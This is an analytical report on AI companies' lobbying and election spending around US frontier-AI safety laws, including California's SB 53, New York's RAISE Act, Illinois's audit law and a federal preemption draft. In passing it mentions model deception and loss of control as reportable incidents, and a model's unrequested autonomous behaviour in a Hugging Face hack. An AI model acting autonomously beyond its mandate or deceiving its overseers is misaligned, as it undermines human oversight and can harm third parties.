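By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). That month, Lehane asked Newsom to exempt OpenAI from most of California's requirements. In *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's finished plan but again called for transparency standards.

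In November, David Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that they wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California. Trump called for "one Federal Standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, but did not say what it should contain. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption. Insurance Journal (2025) described this as the industry's second such defeat of the year and listed Meta, OpenAI and Google among the losers. These companies had argued for a federal standard, which is easier to defend in public than a ban on state laws with no replacement.

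Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as the culmination of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two months earlier, championed the order.

A president cannot override state laws, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains, so Trump pressured the states in other ways. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), he also told the Commerce Department to specify when states with restrictive laws could lose broadband money, and two White House advisers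 to draft a preemption law. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI, but none of these exceptions would have protected SB 53.

In March 2026, the White House published a framework of recommendations to Congress that included the sentence "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted by Common Dreams. That restriction would rule out SB 53 and any successor. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman, called the framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". The companies' lobbying shows that several of them wanted something similar, but not that they wrote the framework.

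Frontier safety was the area where the framework came closest to removing state rules without replacing them. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Officials changed their tone after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In early June, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release.

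### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Trahan, who had long favored stricter oversight of AI, said that Mythos had persuaded her to support the draft.

The draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, Congress would impose federal duties on frontier developers and fund a regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), with $100 million a year. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word, but other parts of the draft are quite different.

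| | SB 53 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required, with no minimum quality | Required, and the Commerce Department can set a minimum quality |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months, by organizations with a federal license |
| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone is hurt or killed | Reportable without actual harm |
| Deception by a model | Reportable in some cases | Not listed as an incident |
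| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Whistleblowers | Protected when they report serious dangers or breaches of the law | Protected only when they report breaches of federal law |

The audits are the biggest addition. The licensed organizations would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The developer would have to show them unredacted documents. The regulator could order extra audits after an incident. The draft's definition of an incident might have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face that summer, which fell outside SB 53's definition.

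Bullock found a serious gap in the audit provisions. The regulator could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear whether a developer would have to fix the problems an auditor found. Much would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical about AI safety.

The power to set a minimum quality for safety frameworks would affect xAI most. Bullock describes xAI's framework as bare-bones and cursory, yet sufficient for SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish more detailed frameworks, so they could expect a federal standard to burden them less than xAI. Any of the three could have supported the provision for competitive reasons, or because it distrusted xAI's precautions.

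It is uncertain how much state law the draft would override. It exempts laws that apply to everyone and laws about what happens after a model's release, such as how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But many state laws do not separate development from use. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. Under that approach, the draft would almost certainly block part of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also block child safety rules that a company can satisfy only by retraining its chatbot.

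Bullock worries most that the draft would block laws states have not written yet. He calls its federal part the best framework proposed so far, but judges the whole draft worse than no law because states would lose the ability to respond until 2029. Three years before the draft appeared, GPT-4 was less than three months old. The draft looks stronger than SB 53, but it could prove weaker than the state laws it would prevent.

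Critics of the draft focused on that loss. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She also said the states would get nothing in return. That is wrong if she meant frontier safety, since no state had anything like the draft's licensing of auditors. Her claim is more accurate for child safety and civil rights, where the states could lose laws without gaining federal ones.

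### How the developers responded

Trade groups gave the clearest industry reactions to the draft. TechNet said it should help advance a conversation about national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. BSA (2026), the software group that Microsoft helped found, called it "credible and substantive". Neither statement shows that the groups' members would accept the audits in exchange for preemption, because a group can welcome the draft for its preemption clause and fight the audits later.

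Google made its own detailed proposal the same month. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggested a private regulator for frontier AI, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Google modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits, and certify before each major release that they had followed their own rules.

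The proposal is very different from the undefined framework Google wanted in March 2025, and on audits it goes further than SB 53. But the audit reports would stay confidential, companies could respond to the findings before the report was final, and industry representatives would sit on the regulator's board. Established developers would therefore have a say in the standards that newcomers had to meet before releasing a model, which is the kind of danger Stigler described.

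Google also wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks. It had backed neither of California's bills, so the claim, if true, must refer to other states.

The table places the companies on the scale from removing state rules to replacing them with stronger ones. It leaves out xAI, whose position was unclear throughout.

| Company | March 2025 | June 2025 | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
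|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removal, with voluntary testing | Preemption, replacement unspecified | Federal standard, contents unspecified | Unclear on the draft |
| Google | Probably a weaker federal rule | Removal, through lobbyists | Federal standard, contents unspecified | Federal rule stronger than SB 53 on audits, weaker on disclosure |
| Meta | Removal of laws that conflicted with White House policy | Removal | Federal standard, contents unspecified | Unclear on the draft |
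| Microsoft | No request | Removal, through lobbyists | Unclear | Unclear, though BSA praised the draft |
| Anthropic | No request | Against removal, for a federal disclosure rule | National standard preferred, but without waiting for Congress | Unclear on the draft |

OpenAI was by then also pursuing a state-by-state strategy, and Anthropic later wrote a federal bill of its own.

Google's move toward a stronger rule is consistent with at least two explanations. Mythos gave every developer new evidence about risk, and Google cited recent advances in cybersecurity and biology as its reason for wanting safeguards. But SB 53 was in force by then and other states were following, so Google may simply have preferred a strict federal rule to a growing number of state ones.

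Anthropic also had a new commercial reason to want a federal statute. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The risk of losing a product so suddenly gave it good reason to prefer settled federal procedures, even demanding ones.

Axios' *Scoop* reported, however, that the White House was negotiating a different exchange with Blackburn, which would combine preemption with laws on children's online safety, deepfakes and age verification. It also reported that Congress was unlikely to use the Obernolte-Trahan draft to set AI policy that session. Blackburn's office said the package would not preempt every state AI law. But if it preempted laws like SB 53, developers would no longer face state rules on catastrophic risk, and the new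 federal rules would cover only other subjects.

### Whether a patchwork really costs more

Companies that ask for one national rule usually argue that complying with many different laws is expensive and that the laws may conflict. There is little evidence of outright conflict. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium to name state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that states used 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions make more work for lawyers, but they do not make compliance impossible. In one apparent conflict, Colorado requires companies to keep some hiring data that Californians might ask them to delete, but California's law exempts data that other laws require a company to keep.

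Frontier safety laws are especially easy to comply with in several states at once. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical transparency requirements. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets these deadlines in all three states.

The complaint about cost is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* recounts that the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt the law. Polis, who had no AI product to sell, feared that a patchwork of state laws would deter innovation and competition.

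In the December order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. This is plausible where the cost is mostly paperwork. If each of the fifty states required separate filings that cost a developer $1 million a year, the $50 million total would be 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, about 0.15% for Anthropic at its pace in the first half of 2026, and little more than 0.01% for Google's parent, Alphabet. But most start-ups are exempt from the frontier laws, so laws like Colorado's are a much bigger threat to them.

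Differences in what the companies sell explain the split over preemption better than paperwork does. If paperwork were the main concern, smaller developers should have wanted preemption most, but Anthropic, which was much smaller than Google or Meta in 2025, opposed the moratorium while they lobbied for it. Meta, Google and OpenAI have huge numbers of consumers, including teenagers, so they are more exposed to state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and children. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have overridden more than 200 state laws, far more than the handful of bills on frontier safety. Meta also released open-weight models. A developer of closed models can block users in one state, but a company that publishes weights cannot keep them out of that state, so the strictest state would in effect decide what Meta could release anywhere.

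Anthropic could therefore also have gained commercially from the moratorium's defeat, because the surviving state laws burdened its competitors more. Amodei's willingness to let a federal standard supersede state laws is only weak evidence against a commercial motive. He was talking about narrow transparency laws, which burden all the large developers about equally, and he did not offer to let a federal standard supersede the consumer laws that troubled OpenAI and Meta.

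Scott Wiener thought calls for a national rule were often a way to avoid any rule. He told Obsolete in 2024 that the companies that tell states to leave an issue to Congress also make it impossible for Congress to act. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and Congress had still not passed a national one.

The moratorium is the best test of his accusation. It contained no uniform rules, so a company that mainly wanted them should have objected on that ground, and Anthropic was the only developer that did so prominently. Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium. They may have hoped to secure the freeze first and negotiate a federal standard later, but a ten-year freeze on state laws would have left them little reason to concede anything in that negotiation. By June 2026 Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, was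 offering audits and federal fines in exchange for a three-year freeze.

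## New York's RAISE Act and the companies' election spending

On June 12, 2025, while Congress was debating whether states should regulate AI, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Six months later the governor signed it on condition that legislators rewrite it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported the result. Donors connected with the two companies then spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a congressional primary whose candidates included Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman who helped write the act. By then the companies' public statements on the law had mostly converged, so the split is visible mainly in the spending.

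### The bill and the final law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that legislators passed, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It required them to publish a safety protocol, show the attorney general a nearly unredacted copy on request, and keep detailed records of their tests. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime committed by a model without meaningful human intervention. It did not require outside audits.

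The release ban resembled a promise all six developers had made in Seoul, but under the ban a court could have overruled a developer's judgment that a model was safe enough.

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed and sign it once legislators agree to enact those changes later. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the bill's entire text and replaced it with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the release ban, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, but Hochul also changed the spending threshold and the maximum fines, which were already specific.

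City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how the sponsors recovered some of what they had lost. Hochul signed the act on December 19. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the final text the following March and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | As passed in June 2025 | Final law |
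|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone is hurt or killed |
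| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislature's version would probably have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That version counted a model's unrequested autonomous behavior as an incident if it was evidence of an increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. The final definition is nearly the same as California's, which the hack did not meet.

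The new office is the main improvement on SB 53. The final text on the New York State Senate's website requires large developers to fund the office and file a statement with it every two years. The office can also write regulations, so New York may be able to tighten parts of the law without another vote.

### Who wanted a weaker bill

AI companies and start-ups had urged Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios, which did not name them. The public opposition came mostly from trade groups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had asked for a veto. The AI Alliance (2025), an open-source coalition that Meta and IBM helped found, told legislators that the bill's duties were unworkable and would fall disproportionately on open models. Alphabet and Meta had focused their New York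 lobbying spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was probably the most active opponent. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Bores said that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and received some "very substantive engagement", but that venture capital groups had declined to propose detailed changes and later spent money to kill the bill.

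Anthropic also criticized the bill. After the legislature's vote, Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill had improved but still had vague definitions, too short a deadline for reporting incidents and no clear chance to correct a deficient safety plan before enforcement. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations were a "real risk to smaller companies". Bores called parts of this misleading and replied that the bill covered only developers spending over $100 million on computing power, which its text confirms. Clark did not say Anthropic opposed the bill, but his objections resembled those trade groups raised against SB 53 in California the same year.

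Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the signed version while calling for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Their support committed them to little extra, since both companies were about to come under nearly identical duties in California. Tech:NYC (2025), a local trade group, also welcomed the alignment with California.

The move to a revenue threshold is hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors, because it probably exempted Safe Superintelligence, as SB 53 had, and could exempt Chinese developers with low revenue. The companies that asked for California's text were asking to exempt some future competitors, presumably because they cared more about reducing their own obligations.

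### Who gave the money

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. It pays for advertising through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to the Federal Election Commission filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025.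 That figure may include pledges or money raised by affiliated groups.

Two thirds of the money in those filings came from Andreessen and Horowitz, though the press often calls Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. Their firm has invested in OpenAI, but it also invests in many other start-ups and has long opposed state AI laws for its own reasons. OpenAI is not among the top donors in the filings, but its president gave $12.5 million to influence AI policy and probably had the company's interests in mind.

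Public First Action, a nonprofit that runs the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a comprehensive law. Its founders are Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI and Google.

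Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the group could not use either gift to influence elections, a restriction that its February announcement had not mentioned. The restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donations on candidates. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC in May, with no such restriction.

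Meta used company money to set up committees that back candidates in California and other states, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, attributed only $1.9 million in federal spending to Meta by late June. Committees that work on state races report to state agencies, so federal totals greatly understate Meta's political spending.

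| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Allowed for election advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million by March 2026 | Personal | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million by March 2026 | Personal | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million by July 2026 | Company | No, according to Anthropic |
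| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Personal | Yes |
| Meta | Its own committees | $65 million planned | Company | Yes |

Anthropic (2026) overstated its case when it wrote in its first announcement that the policies it was paying to promote were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer". They included export controls on AI chips, and in July Anthropic added measures against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Both would protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. The company may well believe that they also make the world safer, but the financial benefit alone would be enough reason to support them.

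### The Bores primary

Bores entered the race for Manhattan's 12th congressional district in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June 2026 primary would almost certainly decide the seat. Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores in December, while Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act. In the advertisements, the group said the act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", Axios reported.

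By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First Action's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end, super PACs had spent $8.15 million against him and $19.26 million for him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary based on federal filings.

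Other totals differ because they include different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave the same figure for Public First, while other reports put it at about $15 million. According to City & State (2026), some of the remaining support for Bores came from a super PAC funded by crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. By any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

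The advertising was largely about who was paying for it. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials during a break in a televised debate in June were about Bores. One from Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In another, which supported Bores, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors to destroy him. The Verge Today (2026) reported that Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, was more direct outside the commercials and said Anthropic had bought Bores. This was an explicit attack on a rival company, but it concerned Anthropic's political influence, not the quality of its products.

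Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, beat Bores by 39.1% to 35%. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor, and he had the support of the city's political establishment. Michael Bloomberg's super PAC spent about $4.3 million on him, according to AI Directory. Bores started with less name recognition than several opponents. The margin was small enough that the $8 million in attacks could have decided the race, but so could Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money. The attacks also made Bores nationally known and helped him attract $19 million in support.

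Leading the Future did not gain much of an ally by defeating Bores. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Fortune reported that in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would scare other candidates away from AI safety. If the network mainly wanted friendlier votes in Congress, the money was poorly spent. It may have been better spent if the aim was to warn state legislators against writing strict AI laws, though the warning is weaker because Bores nearly won.

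### The November results

According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries by early July, and Bores was the only candidate supported by Public First Action who had lost. These records are less impressive than they look, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a deliberate strategy of the crypto industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modeled itself.

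AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They avoided most of the close races in November. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The most Leading the Future spent in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

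The results are a poor test of what voters think about safety laws, although Public First called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Republicans in close races would probably have struggled whoever had paid for their advertisements. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but that doesn't mean they wanted AI developers to publish safety plans.

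In a widely quoted tally, White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Crypto money dominated the spending, including $64 million in a single Ohio Senate race, so the tally is weak evidence of how the AI networks performed.

### What money adds to a letter

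A donation, unlike a letter, shows that the donor values the outcome enough to pay for it, and sometimes roughly how much. If a donor thinks that spending $8 million against a candidate will cut the chance of a costly federal law by half a percentage point, the donation makes sense if the donor would pay more than $1.6 billion to avoid the law. OpenAI's annual revenue is about thirty times that amount, so a donor with a large stake in the company could value avoiding the law that highly out of commercial self-interest alone. So could a donor who believed that the law would help China win the AI race. In terms of the support rule, the donation indicates the combined size of the donor's motives, but not which motive accounts for most of it.

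The amounts are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $40 million about every eleven hours at its pace in the first half of 2026, and Meta takes in $65 million in a little over two hours. The amounts are much larger relative to ordinary lobbying. In 2024, Anthropic spent $720,000 on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Meta about $24 million, according to federal disclosures. Lobbying budgets have grown since then, but Anthropic's two gifts come to more than fifty times its 2024 spending, while Meta's planned election spending is less than three times its own. Anthropic's much larger increase suggests that it cares more about these laws than its letters alone would show, or that it had more catching up to do. In New York, Leading the Future spent more than twenty times as much on attacking Bores as the American Innovators Network was known to have spent on lobbying and advertising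 against his bill and others.

The timing of the attacks on Bores shows that they were not aimed only at the RAISE Act. About $7 million of the spending came after mid-February, by which time Hochul had signed the act and legislators had agreed to weaken it. Leading the Future supported the final law, but CNBC reported that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. He had also promised to regulate AI in Congress, so donors who wanted lighter federal rules had good reason to keep spending, whether or not they also wanted to hurt Anthropic.

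An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) described the primary as part of the wider rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. But the networks' primary records, reported by CNBC, imply that they rarely fought each other. They should have done so in many races if their main aim had been to beat the other company. Apart from Bores, the only defeated candidate either network supported was Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Leading the Future had backed, so the networks can have supported opposing candidates in at most one other primary decided by early July. Most of their money went to building separate groups of friendly legislators, which is how donors usually try to influence policy.

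## Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026: liability, audits and outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026, endorsed the same bill by mid-May, and disagreed again over Massachusetts that summer. Both states started from California's SB 53, so the disputes were mostly about what to add to it. Legislators considered yearly audits, regular outside assessments of the models, and protection from lawsuits.

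### The liability shield in SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defined much as the original RAISE Act had, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its risk assessments. It would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

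People can normally sue a company that injures them through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. SB 3444 would have removed that right only for the largest disasters. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 100 or more people, and the developer had published its documents, the victims would have had to prove recklessness or intent. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who said that fault typically does not matter when a company's activity is highly dangerous.

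Developers would have given up very little in return. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of each topic, without trade secrets. The bill set no fines, so a developer that published nothing would only have gone without the protection. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had asked California to accept similar substitutes in August 2025. Complying with another state's similar rules also counted, so a company that obeyed SB 53, as it already had to, could apparently have gained the protection with no further work.

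Wired reported in April that OpenAI was supporting the bill, as quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a roundup on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax. Wired saw this as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make it liable, and this one would protect it. According to Munis, an OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

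Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, because developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so opposing it would have been a sacrifice if it had been likely to pass.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Wired that the bill had a slim chance of passing and that 90% of people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as he described it, left out the bill's conditions, and that omission may have raised the figure. But legislators would have found the exemption hard to defend even if a much smaller majority had opposed it.

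### Anthropic's alternative and the clause on children

Anthropic supported SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a day before SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's summary, *SB3261* (2026), lists published safety and child protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections, outside audits of large frontier developers, and civil penalties. Cutinello reported in The Daily Line that the bill would apply to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million. Munis found that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including by self-harm.

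That last clause threatened OpenAI much more than Anthropic. Families were already suing OpenAI over suicides, while Anthropic does not allow users under 18. The same difference mattered in California, where Governor Newsom signed a chatbot safety law in September, known as Adam's Law for a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law's requirements because of its age limit. Anthropic could therefore support strict rules on children's use of chatbots with little effect on its own business. SB 3261 is the Illinois bill that best fits the theory that Anthropic was trying to burden a competitor.

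### Why OpenAI changed its position

In the second week of May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". A later edition of Miller's *It's just a bill* relays Transformer's report of her explanation. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward "harmonization" with national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for approval.

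The bill's text supports part of this account. SB 3444 accepted compliance with other states' rules, and it would have lapsed once federal rules covered the same issues. But developers had to meet its publishing requirements only to qualify for the liability protection, and without that protection the bill would have required almost nothing. A company can hardly support such a bill while taking no position on the protection. OpenAI's spokesperson had also defended the bill's approach to Wired for an article about the liability protection.

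By the time Niedermeyer testified, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, an older bill whose entire text the Senate replaced with material that originated in SB 3261. The new text covered catastrophic risks, and the resulting law has no provisions on chatbots or children. It is unclear who asked for the chatbot and child provisions to be dropped, but they were the part of SB 3261 that would have been most expensive for OpenAI. Anthropic endorsed SB 315 without them, so burdening OpenAI was probably not its main reason for supporting SB 3261.

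OpenAI had other reasons to switch. The Wired report had caused an outcry, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Politicians had also become more receptive to regulation since the Mythos announcement in April. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested OpenAI may have seen "which way the wind is blowing". The Hugging Face hack came later, in the summer, so it cannot have been a reason.

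The most likely explanation is that OpenAI gave up an embarrassing bill with little chance of passing and accepted a fairly mild law instead. Its beliefs about risk may also have changed, but the testimony Transformer quoted mentions no new evidence of danger.

SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The Senate had passed SB 315 a day earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert. The legislature finished work on that bill on May 29, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

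### What the Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's and New York's laws in its definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) names the compulsory audits as the act's most notable addition. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departure from the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

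Auditors can establish that a developer ignored its own safety framework, which outsiders could not easily do under SB 53. Illinois, like California, sets no minimum quality for these frameworks, so auditors cannot establish that one was too weak. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the act does not entitle the state to a fuller one. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not change existing liability law, so people injured in a catastrophe can still sue for negligence, a right SB 3444 would have removed.

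Some legislators doubted that the auditors would be competent. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments specified who could perform the audits and how to protect confidential information, and gave developers more time. The amendments responded to requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans, so it is hard to tell which changes Anthropic wanted.

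TechNet still objected on May 20 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the TechNet members the bill would affect most, had both endorsed it. Another group, NetChoice, told a House committee on May 26, in testimony titled *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that the audits created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". The first audits were more than a year and a half away, so its objection to the timeline was weaker than its argument about standards. Hardly anyone had experience auditing a frontier developer.

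### The Massachusetts proposal

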